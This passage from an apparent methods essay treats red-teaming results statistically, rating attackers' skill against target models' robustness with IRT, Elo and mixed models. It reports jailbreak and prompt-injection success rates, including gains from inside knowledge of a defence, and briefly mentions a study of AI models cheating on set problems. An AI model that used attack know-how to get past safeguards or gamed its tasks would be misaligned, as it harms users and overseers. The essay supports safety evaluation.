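ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a*(θ − β)

A target model with a high *a* nearly always falls to attackers whose skill is well above β and almost never to those well below it. With a low *a*, skill matters less, and even weak attackers succeed fairly often. Take two more target models, C and D:

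| | Against C (*a* = 0.5, β = 1) | Against D (*a* = 2, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (θ = 1) | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Novices (θ = −1) | 26.9% | 4.7% |

C has the higher β, but it is more robust than D only against attackers with a skill above about 0.33. Against less skilled attackers, D is much safer. The comparison now depends on the attacker's skill, so ranking models by β alone can mislead a developer who mainly worries about novices.

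The extra parameter also makes a success against a target model with a high *a* contribute more to an attacker's estimated skill than a success against one with a low *a*. A dozen or so target models add few parameters, so an analyst can easily fit both versions and see whether the order changes.

### When the target model is the test taker

Anyone comparing published ratings should first check which side is taking the test. Researchers who build safety benchmarks often treat the target model as the test taker and a safe response as the correct answer. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, do this for six benchmarks, and Stanford AIMS Lab uses the same arrangement. The symbols then change places:

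| | Attacker as test taker | Target model as test taker |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome scored as 1 | The attack succeeds | The target model resists |
| Target model's robustness | β | θ |
| Strength of the attack | θ | *b* (Spagliardi and colleagues) or β (Stanford AIMS Lab) |
| Discrimination belongs to | The target model | The attack |

For the Rasch model this is only a change of labels, since the chance of resisting is 1 − *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(β − θ)). But the meaning of "difficult" reverses, because a difficult benchmark item is an attack that target models struggle to resist, whereas a difficult goal is one that attackers struggle to achieve. A fixed benchmark prompt also combines its writer's skill with the difficulty of its goal, so its strength corresponds to θ − δ.

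The change of roles matters in the two-parameter model because discrimination now describes the attack. Spagliardi and colleagues chose this model over the Rasch model because some prompts separate safe from unsafe target models much more sharply than others. Across the six benchmarks, the standard deviation of discrimination ranged from 46% of its mean on SimpleSafetyTests to 97% on the biology part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

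However, the ranking of target models changed little. On every benchmark, the rank correlation between the fitted ratings and the plain share of safe responses was at least 0.97, as one would expect when every target model answers the same prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that the fitted ratings separate target models whose safety scores are bunched near 100%. On a benchmark of 1,000 human-written attacks, 67 of 77 target models scored above 95%, but their fitted ratings ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

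Some of this extra separation comes from the log-odds scale. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% are 3.8 apart in log-odds even before anyone fits a statistical model. A score of 99.9% on 1,000 prompts means one unsafe response, so a second would lower the rating noticeably.

### From a single fit to a running rating

Chess organisations needed a way to update ratings after each game without refitting the whole record. The system they adopted, devised by the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, follows from the same likelihood. For one attempt with outcome *y* (1 for a success and 0 for a failure), the log-likelihood is

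ℓ = *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

When θ rises slightly, *p* rises at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). The slope of ℓ with respect to θ is therefore

[*y*/*p* − (1 − *y*)/(1 − *p*)] · *p*(1 − *p*) = *y* − *p*

Since β enters the equation with a minus sign, its slope is −(*y* − *p*). Moving both ratings a small step η uphill gives

θ ← θ + η(*y* − *p*)
β ← β − η(*y* − *p*)

This is the Elo update, in which the attacker gains the points the target model loses, and a surprising result moves the ratings further than an expected one. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) gives a derivation of this kind, and *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size. Each result moves the ratings by a fixed fraction of the slope and is not used again.

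Chess ratings use different units. A player with an advantage of *D* points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), so 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. On this scale, the gap of 2.9 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition would be about 500 points, and the gap of 0.27 between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be about 47.

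### RedTeam Arena

The closest working example of joint estimation in red teaming is RedTeam Arena, a game platform. LMSYS, the research group behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, launched it in September 2024 with Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, and the BASI community. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* announcement describes the first game, Bad Words, in which players try to make a target model say a particular phrase. According to the instructions published with the code, the program picks the target model and phrase at random and gives the player 60 seconds.

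Skilled players can play as many rounds as they like, but they can't choose which target models they face because the draw is random. This keeps the ratings free of much of the confounding that free choice creates in other contests.

LMSYS rated players, target models and phrases (which it calls prompts) together with a method it named "Extended Elo". Each round is a game between a player on one side and a combination of target model and prompt on the other. The player wins with probability

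*P*(win) = e^player / (e^player + e^(model + prompt))

where each word stands for the corresponding rating. Dividing through by e^player shows that the log-odds of a win are the player's rating minus the target model's and the prompt's, or θ − β − δ.

Extended Elo rates target models and prompts separately, whereas an ordinary Elo system could treat each pair of target model and prompt as one opponent. LMSYS argues against rating pairs because a single rating can't show whether the target model or the prompt made the round hard, and because there are too many pairs. With *M* target models and *R* prompts, rating pairs requires *M* × *R* opponent ratings, while Extended Elo needs only *M* + *R*. For 20 target models and 500 prompts, that means 520 ratings instead of 10,000. In Extended Elo, each round also provides information about every other round with the same target model or prompt.

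The drawback is that Extended Elo assumes the two ratings simply add. If one target model has been trained specifically against a certain phrase, Extended Elo has no parameter for that combination, so it spreads the effect over the general ratings of the target model and the phrase.

After each round, Extended Elo takes one gradient step for all three ratings. Suppose that the player's rating is 0, the target model's is 1 and the prompt's is 0.5, and that the step size is 0.1. The log-odds are 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the player has an 18.2% chance of winning. If the player wins, the result exceeds the prediction by 1 − 0.182 = 0.818, and each rating moves by 0.1 × 0.818 = 0.082:

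| | Before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 0 | 0.082 | −0.018 |
| Target model | 1 | 0.918 | 1.018 |
| Prompt | 0.5 | 0.418 | 0.518 |
| Predicted chance of success | 18.2% | 22.2% | 17.4% |

One successful attack can't show whether the player was good, the target model weak or the prompt easy, so all three ratings change by the same amount. Only further rounds with other combinations of player, model and prompt can separate their effects. If the ratings are already correct, the rare large changes after a success balance the frequent small changes after a failure.

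The announcement codes the outcome as 1 "if the player won (or forfeited)", so a player who gives up would gain rating points and the target model would lose them. This is probably a mistake in the description, but the same wording appears in a later copy, Arena's *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform*. If the program did work this way, target models that made players give up would have looked weak.

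LMSYS promised to publish a write-up of the method and release the data. The write-up, *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024), describes a running version of the method and one that fits all the data at once. It confirms that RedTeam Arena used the running version.

They describe converting the ratings to Elo points by multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, rather than multiplying by 174 to match the chess scale. They rightly call this cosmetic, since it doesn't affect the predictions. But a reader who applied the chess formula to the converted ratings would read a gap of one log-odds unit as odds of 10 to 1, when the real odds are 2.7 to 1.

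In October 2026, Arena's copy of the announcement still included a promise to open the data "after a short responsible disclosure delay", but there is no sign of a release. It is also unclear whether the game still runs. The records would be useful for measuring how much the ranking of target models changes after adjusting for who was playing, and for testing whether the ratings for target models and prompts combine additively.

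### Attackers learn and fixed target models do not

LMSYS had already stopped using running ratings on its main leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models and vote for the better one. It ranked the models by Elo from the launch in May 2023 and switched to a single Bradley-Terry fit that December, when it had more than 130,000 votes.

A running rating depends on the order of the results. Suppose an attacker and a target model both start at 0, the step size is 0.4, and the attacker succeeds once and fails once. The attacker finishes 0.08 below the target model if the success comes first, and 0.08 above it if the failure comes first. Fitting both results at once gives them equal ratings in either case. A smaller step reduces this effect but makes the ratings respond more slowly to new results.

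According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* announcement, a running rating was unnecessary because LMSYS had the complete record of votes and most of the language models were static, so old votes were as informative as new ones. The switch left the ranking almost unchanged but produced better confidence intervals, which were wider for language models with few votes.

LMSYS added that companies can change a hosted language model without notice, so it began to rate dated versions separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS said the scores might differ because the voters or their questions had changed in between. It put the March version back online to collect new votes, and that version's performance held up in the first 1,000.

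This argument for a single fit applies to the target models but not to the attackers. A fixed version of a target model doesn't change during a contest, but attackers practise, share methods and learn which approaches work. *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems* (Pelánek, 2016) draws the same distinction for students. Basic IRT assumes that a student's skill is constant, which is reasonable during one test, while Elo can track changing skill.

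Suppose target models E and F both have a robustness of 1, and attackers' skill rises from −1 in the first week of a contest to 1 in the second. E is available in both weeks, but F is added in the second. Attacks on E succeed 11.9% of the time in the first week and 50% in the second, while attacks on F succeed 50% of the time. If E receives equal numbers of attempts in both weeks, its overall ASR is 31%. A single fit to both weeks that assumes constant skill would estimate F's robustness as 0.8 lower than E's, or about 140 Elo points, even though their true robustness is equal.

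By the end of the second week, a running rating gives little weight to E's early results, and E and F have about the same rating. A running rating therefore works better than a constant-skill fit when attackers improve substantially, target models join at different times, and attackers keep attacking the older ones.

But the running rating is also flawed, because E's rating falls during the second week although E hasn't changed. Each target model faces many attackers, so its rating is updated far more often than any one attacker's, and most of the attackers' improvement is recorded as a loss of robustness. The analyst can't detect this mistake from the results alone, because raising every attacker's skill by 2 has the same effect on success rates as lowering every target model's robustness by 2. The analyst has to add the information that E stayed the same.

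One can do this by giving each target model a single β for the whole contest while letting each attacker's θ change from week to week. The rise in successes against E then shows that the attackers improved by 2, and F correctly gets the same robustness as E. This keeps the advantages of a single fit, including its use of the full record, but it requires more skill parameters.

A running system can approximate the same thing with unequal step sizes. Pelánek suggests separate rules for students and questions, because a question usually collects far more answers than a student gives. One of the rules he reports sets the step to 1/(1 + 0.05*n*) after *n* answers. For a target model with 12,000 attempts, the step would be about 0.002, so its rating would hardly move. But the 50 most active entrants in the prompt injection competition averaged nearly 4,800 attempts each. The same rule would shrink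 their steps to about 0.004, and their ratings would miss most of what they learned later unless attackers' steps had a minimum size.

Even then, the equation will probably be only roughly right. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena votes, and rejected it on all eight. Elo and closely related methods still predicted results better than more flexible methods on six of them. The flexible methods had too many parameters for the number of games each player had played, and did better only where data was plentiful. Most entrants in a red-team contest make few attempts, so a simple equation is likely to predict their results better than a separate success rate for every pair of attacker and target model.

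Good predictions don't guarantee a good ranking, though. Tang and colleagues warn that when pairings are arbitrary, Elo can fail to rank players consistently, even if a true order exists. Contests that let attackers choose their target models run this risk, which RedTeam Arena's random draw reduces somewhat.

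## When the data can separate skill from robustness

A fitting program may print a rating for every target model even when the recorded attempts aren't enough to determine those ratings. Statisticians call a quantity **identified** if unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible value for it. Whether robustness is identified depends mainly on which attackers tried which models, and an analyst can check this before fitting anything.

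### Free constants

The basic equation always leaves one number undetermined, the zero point of the scale, and the analyst can fix it by setting the average skill to 0. If the data leave a second number undetermined, the analyst can't fully separate skill from robustness.

Suppose that one pool of attackers attacked only target model A, another pool attacked only target model B, and nobody belonged to both pools.

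1. Add any number *c* to the skill of everyone who attacked B and to B's robustness. The log-odds of each attempt on B are still (θ + *c*) − (β_B + *c*) = θ − β_B, and the attempts on A don't involve *c*.
2. The likelihood is therefore the same for every *c*, while the gap β_B − β_A changes by *c*, so every possible gap fits the data equally well.

More attempts of the same kind don't help. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) write in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that "no amount of data" can settle the order of two items in separate groups. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) gives the same argument for Bradley-Terry strengths, where doubling every strength in one group leaves the likelihood unchanged.

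The record forms a graph with a dot for each attacker and each target model. A line joins an attacker to a target model if the attacker made at least one attempt on it. The data are **connected** if the lines form a path between every two target models. In the example above, the graph has two separate pieces. A single attacker who attempts both A and B would join them and remove the second free number.

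The link can also be indirect. If nobody attacked both A and B, but some people attacked A and M while others attacked B and M, the gap between A and B is the gap between A and M minus the gap between B and M.

Including goal difficulty δ makes the requirement stricter, because the log-odds are then θ − β − δ. Two pools that pursue the same goals but share no attackers or target models are still not comparable, since adding *c* to the skills and robustness values of one pool leaves the log-odds unchanged. Shared attackers aren't enough either if they pursue entirely different goals against A and B, because raising B's robustness and lowering the difficulty of B's goals by the same amount also leaves the log-odds unchanged. A target model that both pools attacked does link them, provided that within each pool the same attackers pursued the same goals against it and the other target models.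 A fixed attack prompt used in both pools also links them, because its strength doesn't depend on who submits it.

The two-parameter model gives each target model its own discrimination. Doubling every skill and robustness while halving every discrimination does not change the predictions, so the analyst must fix the unit of the scale as well as its zero. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fix both in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*.

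### Workers and firms

Labour economists have studied this problem in detail. A firm may have high average wages because it pays everybody well, or because it employs people who would earn a lot anywhere. Similarly, a model may have a high ASR because it is not robust, or because its attackers are skilled.

In *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999) separated the effects of workers and firms on pay using records of over a million French workers and more than 500,000 firms. In their equation, the logarithm of pay is the sum of a worker term, a firm term, the effects of observed characteristics such as experience, and an error. People who change jobs make it possible to estimate the firm term separately from the worker term. If workers usually take a pay cut when they move from one firm to another, the new firm probably pays less for the same worker. In red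 teaming, an attacker who tries several target models is the equivalent of a worker who changes jobs.

The adjustment can matter a lot. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) reports that differences between firms accounted for 39% of the variance in US log earnings from 2007 to 2013, but firms' own pay policies explained only 10%. Much of the rest of the difference between firms came from which workers they employed.

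Bonhomme and his co-authors also describe a simple way to find connected data. In red-team terms, the method starts with one attacker, adds every target model that person attacked, adds everyone who attacked any of those models, and continues until there is nothing new to add. Economists usually keep the largest connected set and drop the rest.

A contest with 13 target models and hundreds of entrants will nearly always pass this test, but the connection may be weak. *Branching Fixed Effects* (2025) illustrates this with a network of five firms where removing one link cuts a firm off from the other four. If only one entrant attacked both an older group of target models and a newer group, every comparison between the groups depends on how that person happened to do.

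The wage equation allows good workers to concentrate in high-paying firms because it has separate terms for workers and firms. However, it requires that the choice of firm be unrelated to the error, an assumption called exogenous mobility. Likewise, skilled attackers can favor robust target models without biasing the red-team estimates. The assumption fails if entrants choose a target model because they already know a trick that works on that model in particular, which makes the model look weaker than it would be against other people with the same general skill.

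Economists still argue about how often exogenous mobility holds. *Do Firm Effects Add Up?* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the estimates. The gap between two firm effects may describe how pay changed for people who moved, but concluding that the firms caused the change requires additional conditions. Similarly, a fitted gap between A and B may accurately describe the attackers who tried both without predicting how other attackers would fare.

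### Target models that nobody breaks

Connected data can still produce infinite estimates. In 1957 Lester Ford found the exact condition for finite, unique estimates in the Bradley-Terry model. Here the players are attackers and target models, and each attempt is a game that one of them wins. However the players are divided into two groups, some player in each group must have beaten some player in the other. Equivalently, if an arrow runs from the winner of each game to the loser, there must be a path along the arrows from any player to any other. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), the same condition applies whichever of the usual rules the analyst uses to fix the zero point.

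*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a simpler check that is sufficient but not necessary. The data pass if the graph is connected and, in every pair that met, each side won at least once. Few red-team contests would pass, because most attackers never break the hardest target models, but the arrows may still connect all the attackers and models by longer routes.

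A target model that survives all 200 attempts on it fails Ford's condition, so its best-fitting robustness is infinite. The data do support a lower limit, namely the robustness at which 200 straight failures would have only a 5% chance. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, this means solving (1 − *p*)^200 = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1.5%, or −4.19 in log-odds. The limit is then θ + 4.19, so it depends on who failed:

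| Who made the 200 attempts | 95% lower limit on robustness |
|---|---|
| Experts (θ = 1) | 5.2 |
| Half by experts, half by novices | 4.6 |
| Novices (θ = −1) | 3.2 |

These limits assume that the attackers' skills are known from their results against other target models. A target model with a robustness of 4 would survive 200 attempts by novices about a quarter of the time, but 200 attempts by experts less than 0.01% of the time. A result of no successful attacks in 200 attempts is therefore hard to interpret without some evidence about the attackers.

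Maximum likelihood can't rank two unbroken target models against each other, even if one survived 200 attempts and the other 20,000. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives a method for sorting pairs of players into those with an ordinary estimated probability, those with an estimate of exactly 0 or 1, and those with "no basis for comparison". Butler and Whelan recommend doing this before fitting. Otherwise the program converges very slowly or stops at its iteration limit, and an analyst may mistake the large number it has reached for an estimate.

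Attackers who never succeed cause the same problem in reverse. Almost three quarters of the entrants in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest had no breaks, so a fit that gives every entrant a free skill parameter would estimate their skills at minus infinity. An attacker with that skill would fail against any model, so these entrants' failures would contribute nothing to the target models' ratings.

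Analysts often solve the problem with a **prior**, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), ten of the thirteen AI models tested never succeeded at a team task, so the data couldn't identify how a change in conditions affected those models' odds of success. The study used normal priors with a standard deviation of 2 in its regression.

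The estimated robustness of an unbroken target model depends heavily on the prior. Suppose experts made all 200 attempts and the prior is a bell curve centred on 1.5, halfway between A and B. The most probable robustness is 5.0 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 6.1 if it is 2, and 7.3 if it is 4. All three estimates are based on the same 200 failures, so a rating for an unbroken target model should be published with the prior used.

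### Attackers with one or two attempts

When each attacker has a free skill parameter, an attacker who makes only one attempt provides no information about the target models, because that attacker's parameter can be set to fit the result perfectly. An attacker who tries model A once and model B once provides information about the models only if exactly one attempt succeeds.

In the running example, an expert breaks only B with probability 36.6% and only A with probability 13.4%. A novice breaks only B with probability 11.4% and only A with probability 4.2%. The ratio is about 2.7 in both cases, and its natural logarithm is 1, the true gap. An analyst can therefore estimate the gap by dividing the number of people who broke only B by the number who broke only A and taking the logarithm. The mix of experts and novices doesn't affect the result. Statisticians call this conditional estimation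 because it conditions on each attacker's total number of successes.

Estimating each attacker's skill along with the robustness values gives a different answer. For an attacker with one success in two attempts, the best-fitting skill is midway between the two robustness values, so the predicted log-odds of breaking B are half the gap between them. Among attackers with exactly one success, 73% broke B, which corresponds to log-odds of 1, so the estimated gap is 2, twice the true value. Recruiting more attackers doesn't help because each one adds another skill to estimate.

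Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this kind of failure in 1948. The bias shrinks as each attacker makes more attempts, and it should be small for someone with 80. Entrants outside the top 50 in the prompt injection competition averaged roughly that many, but many of them probably made only a handful.

Thin data do less harm to the wage equation because it is linear. Under its assumptions, they make the estimated gap between two firms noisy but don't bias it. Bias does appear when economists use the estimates to measure how strongly good workers concentrate in high-paying firms. If an error makes a firm's term too high, it makes the terms of the firm's workers too low, which pushes the estimated correlation below the real one. Borovičková and Shimer (2019), in *High Wage Workers Work for High Wage Firms*, found a correlation between 0.4 and 0.6 in Austrian records, where the method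 of Abowd and his co-authors suggested none.

In red teaming this error has the opposite sign, because robustness is subtracted in the equation. If a target model's estimated robustness is too high, its attackers' estimated skills are too high as well. An analyst who correlates the fitted skills with the fitted robustness values could therefore wrongly conclude that strong attackers favored robust target models. This risk is greatest when target models have few attempts or are weakly connected.

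Bonhomme and colleagues recommend a check that would work here too. They start with well-connected data, randomly remove a growing share of the people who link the firms, and plot the estimate each time. If the estimate moves steadily in one direction as links are removed, the original estimate was probably biased.

### Fixed and random effects

The fits described so far use **fixed effects**, which let each attacker's skill take any value. With **random effects**, the analyst assumes that skills follow a distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its spread from the data. A **mixed model** has both fixed and random effects. Ganguli and colleagues' regression on data from Anthropic's crowdworkers was a mixed model with a random offset for each worker.

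Random effects pull estimates based on little data towards the average. Suppose skills have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker has tried only B, with its robustness of 1:

| Successes against B | Fixed-effects skill | Most probable random-effects skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | +∞ | 1.0 |
| 20 of 20 | +∞ | 2.8 |
| 0 of 2 | −∞ | −0.4 |

*Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) describes this as accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance, which is most attractive when few workers move between firms. Random effects also let the analysis include the thousands of entrants who never broke anything.

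The standard mixed-effects model assumes that attackers on every target model come from the same distribution of skill. This is often reasonable in the experiments for which statisticians developed such models. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* gives the example of several kinds of seed planted in plots across several fields. Some fields are more fertile than others, but the experimenter decides which seed goes where. In an open contest, attackers choose their own targets, and their choices may depend on their skill.

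Suppose model A is 1 unit more robust than model B, and 100 attackers each make many attempts on only one of the two. Model A gets 40 experts and 10 novices, while B gets 10 experts and 40 novices. The data are disconnected because no attacker tries both models, so a fixed-effects fit cannot estimate the difference in robustness. A random-effects fit assumes that the two groups of 50 are equally skilled on average, and rates A about 0.2 units less robust than B.

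The software may not give any warning. Abowd and McKinney (2023), in *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research*, consider it an advantage that mixed models yield an estimate for every worker and firm, connected or not. They recommend wider use of these models, partly because good implementations avoid the bias caused by having few job-changers. But they point out that the jobs people actually hold are not a random subset of all possible jobs, as they could be in an experiment. For someone ranking target models, an estimate that doesn't need connected data is only partly an advantage, because it relies on the assumption about skill in place of the missing comparison.

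If attackers try several target models each, the bias is smaller. The random-effects estimate then combines comparisons within attackers with comparisons between them, and gives more weight to those within attackers as each person makes more attempts. Analysts can also let an attacker's expected skill depend on which target models they attacked, an approach called correlated random effects. This addresses much of the objection if attackers overlap across models, but it can't separate skill from robustness when the data are disconnected.

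A sensible check is to fit the data twice, once with random effects and once by conditional estimation, which makes no assumption about the distribution of skill. If the two rankings differ by more than chance would explain, strong attackers probably favored some target models, and the conditional estimate is more trustworthy.

### How many attempts, and by whom

With *n* attempts and a success rate of *p*, the estimated log-odds have a variance of about 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)). Suppose experts and novices each make 100 attempts on A and 100 on B. Adding the variances for A and B and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap:

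| | Variance for A | Variance for B | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.30 |
| Novices | 0.221 | 0.095 | 0.56 |
| Both together | | | 0.27 |

The true gap is 1, so the novices' attempts alone would often fail to show convincingly that A is more robust. Novices make half the attempts but supply only 22% of the information. If experts made all 400 attempts, the standard error would fall to 0.21.

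Bong and Rinaldo's analysis gives the general rule that a contest is less informative the further apart the two sides are in strength. Experts attacking a very weak target model also provide little information, since they nearly always succeed. An organiser with a limited budget should therefore look for attackers who sometimes break each target model and sometimes don't.

The balance of the table also matters. The next figures assume 1,000 attempts on each target model, with experts making a given share of the attempts on A and novices making the same share of those on B:

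| Experts' share on A | Experts' share on B | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.15 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.27 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0% | No estimate |

Joint estimation still works well when the imbalance is moderate. At 80/20, where the raw ASRs misrank the target models, the organiser needs only about 50% more attempts to match the precision of a balanced design. At 99/1 the data are still connected, but a gap of 1 would be hard to distinguish from no gap.

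Indirect links also require more attempts for the same precision. Suppose one group of experts makes 100 attempts on each of A and M, and a different group makes 100 on each of M and B, where M has a robustness of 1.5. If the analyst estimates each group's skill separately, the estimated gap between A and B has a standard error of 0.42. If one group attacks both A and B, the standard error falls to 0.30 with half as many attempts.

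Comparing robust target models with similar ASRs takes many attempts. In the prompt injection competition, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 1.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ASR of 1.0%. For that gap to be twice its standard error, each target model would need about 10,000 attempts from the same mix of attackers. The competition averaged about 21,000 attempts per target model, so it probably had enough attempts, but there may not have been enough overlap between the groups of attackers who tried each model.

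All these standard errors assume that attempts are independent once skill and robustness are accounted for. Attempts by one person on one target model are likely to succeed or fail together, since someone who finds a working method will reuse it. With a correlation of only 0.05 between such attempts, the combined standard error rises from 0.27 to 0.65 if one person makes all 100 attempts in each cell of the first table. It rises only to 0.32 if ten people make ten attempts each. Recruiting more attackers is therefore usually better than asking the same ones for more attempts, as long as the analyst avoids the Neyman-Scott bias.

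The most reliable design is **crossed**, with every attacker trying every target model, ideally on the same goals. Attackers learn as they go, so the organiser should also randomise the order. Crossing is difficult when expert time is scarce. The seven specialists in *Render Before Reading* worked a total of 144 hours. With 13 target models, each specialist would have about 95 minutes per model.

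A less demanding option is to assign each attacker a few target models at random, with heavy overlap between assignments. This keeps the data connected and makes the random-effects assumption true by design, at least until people drop out. However, attackers can't specialise in the target models that interest them, so the evaluation is less realistic and may miss some of the best attacks. A compromise is to assign the target models for the first part of each person's attempts and let them choose for the rest. The assigned attempts could then provide the basis for comparison, while the free ones could reveal new weaknesses.

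### Mixed models in official guidance

Two government bodies have recently promoted mixed and hierarchical models for evaluating AI. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It presents generalised linear mixed models, which are mixed models for outcomes such as right or wrong, as a promising option.

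The NIST report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, or performance on all similar questions. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and treated question difficulty as a random effect. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows that intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. Two language models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. The mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simpler methods did, but it required stronger assumptions.

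These analyses include terms for language models and questions but not for attackers, though the same distinction applies well to attackers. "A is more robust than B against these 50 people" and "A is more robust than B against people like these" are different claims, and only the second requires the analyst to account for which 50 people took part. The random effect needs more care with attackers, however. Question difficulty can't be related to which model is answering, because language models don't choose their benchmark questions, but attackers in an open contest can choose which models to attack, so their skill may be related to the model they face.

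*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It fits hierarchical Bayesian models, which use data from related groups to improve each group's estimate and priors to keep the estimates within a plausible range. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 results.

In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated accuracy of 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the items tested reasoning. HiBayES instead puts overall performance midway between the two domains. Similarly, when a few prolific attackers make most of the attempts, a pooled ASR mostly reflects their results.

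On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, language models tended to pass all their repeated tries at a task or fail them all. Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution, fitted these results much better than an ordinary binomial model. Red-team analysts could use the same model for attackers who either find a repeatable method or fail every time.

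HiBayES doesn't include attackers as a factor either. Its levels are language models, domains, subdomains, items and repeats, and the paper mentions red teaming only as something future work might predict from automated tests. Other AI studies have fitted mixed models without estimating attacker skill. Feffer and colleagues used one for their 22,500 attacks, but a single language model wrote all of them. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) included random effects for the AI model and the problem in its analysis of AI models that may cheat on the problems they are set. The standard deviations were 1.13 and 1.07, so an increase of one standard deviation in either effect multiplied the odds of cheating by about three.

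Adding attackers to HiBayES would take only one more term, but its example priors would need changing. In the first two demonstrations, the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its weight on standard deviations below 0.2 in log-odds. The eight attacking programs tested by Alotaibi and colleagues covered a range of 1.5 on one target model and 2.2 on the other. With the same prior for attackers who had made only a few attempts each, the fit would treat most of the differences in skill as noise, and the robustness ratings would move back towards the raw ASRs.

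## What an attacker's skill rating measures

An attacker's skill θ is the value that makes the predicted number of successes match the actual number, given the target models and goals the attacker faced. Suppose two attackers each succeed in 12 of 100 attempts on goals of average difficulty. One attacked target model A, which has a robustness β of 2, and the other attacked target model B, which has a robustness of 1. Both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 12%, which is about −2 in log-odds, so the attacker who faced A has a skill of about 0 and the one who faced B has a skill of about −1. Their ratings differ only because A is more robust than B.

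*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) applies item response theory to people and language models answering the same questions, and calls the difference between skill and difficulty the "skill gap". Ganguli and colleagues plotted crowdworkers' effectiveness with the average worker set to zero and a 95% confidence interval for each estimate.

An attacker's skill rating only summarises results, so it does not directly measure talent. An attacker can get good results by knowing a lot about one target model, by having access to other people's techniques, or by being generally clever. The rating also does not measure the best the attacker could do with more time.

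### Techniques, inside knowledge and time

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests happen to separate access to techniques from skill in using them. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer choose another 500. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the goals in at least one of five areas, such as biological threats or cyberattacks.

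| | Random combinations | Expert's combinations | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | 3.8 |

The expert's combinations and the random ones drew on the same pool of techniques, and the expert didn't tailor combinations to any particular target model, so the difference reflects judgement about what to combine. The expert's advantage is much larger on Grok than on Gemini in percentage points (71 against 44), but almost the same in log-odds, as the equation θ − β predicts. The match is this close partly by luck, because the random combinations succeeded only 18 times on Gemini. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood both sets, so their results don't show how much the expert's judgement helped.

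Inside knowledge can also make an attacker much more successful. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search for prompt injections against MELON, a defence that relies partly on the attacker not knowing how it works. The search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% when the researchers supplied it. The search method was the same, but the success rate rose by 1.8 in log-odds, nearly the difference between an expert and a novice in the running example.

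The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. An expert given one hour per model would break a model that takes 10 minutes and fail on one that takes 7 hours. A rating based on those sessions would describe what the expert can do in an hour, and using it to predict what happens in a day would be a mistake.

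### A copier, a specialist and an expert with hard goals

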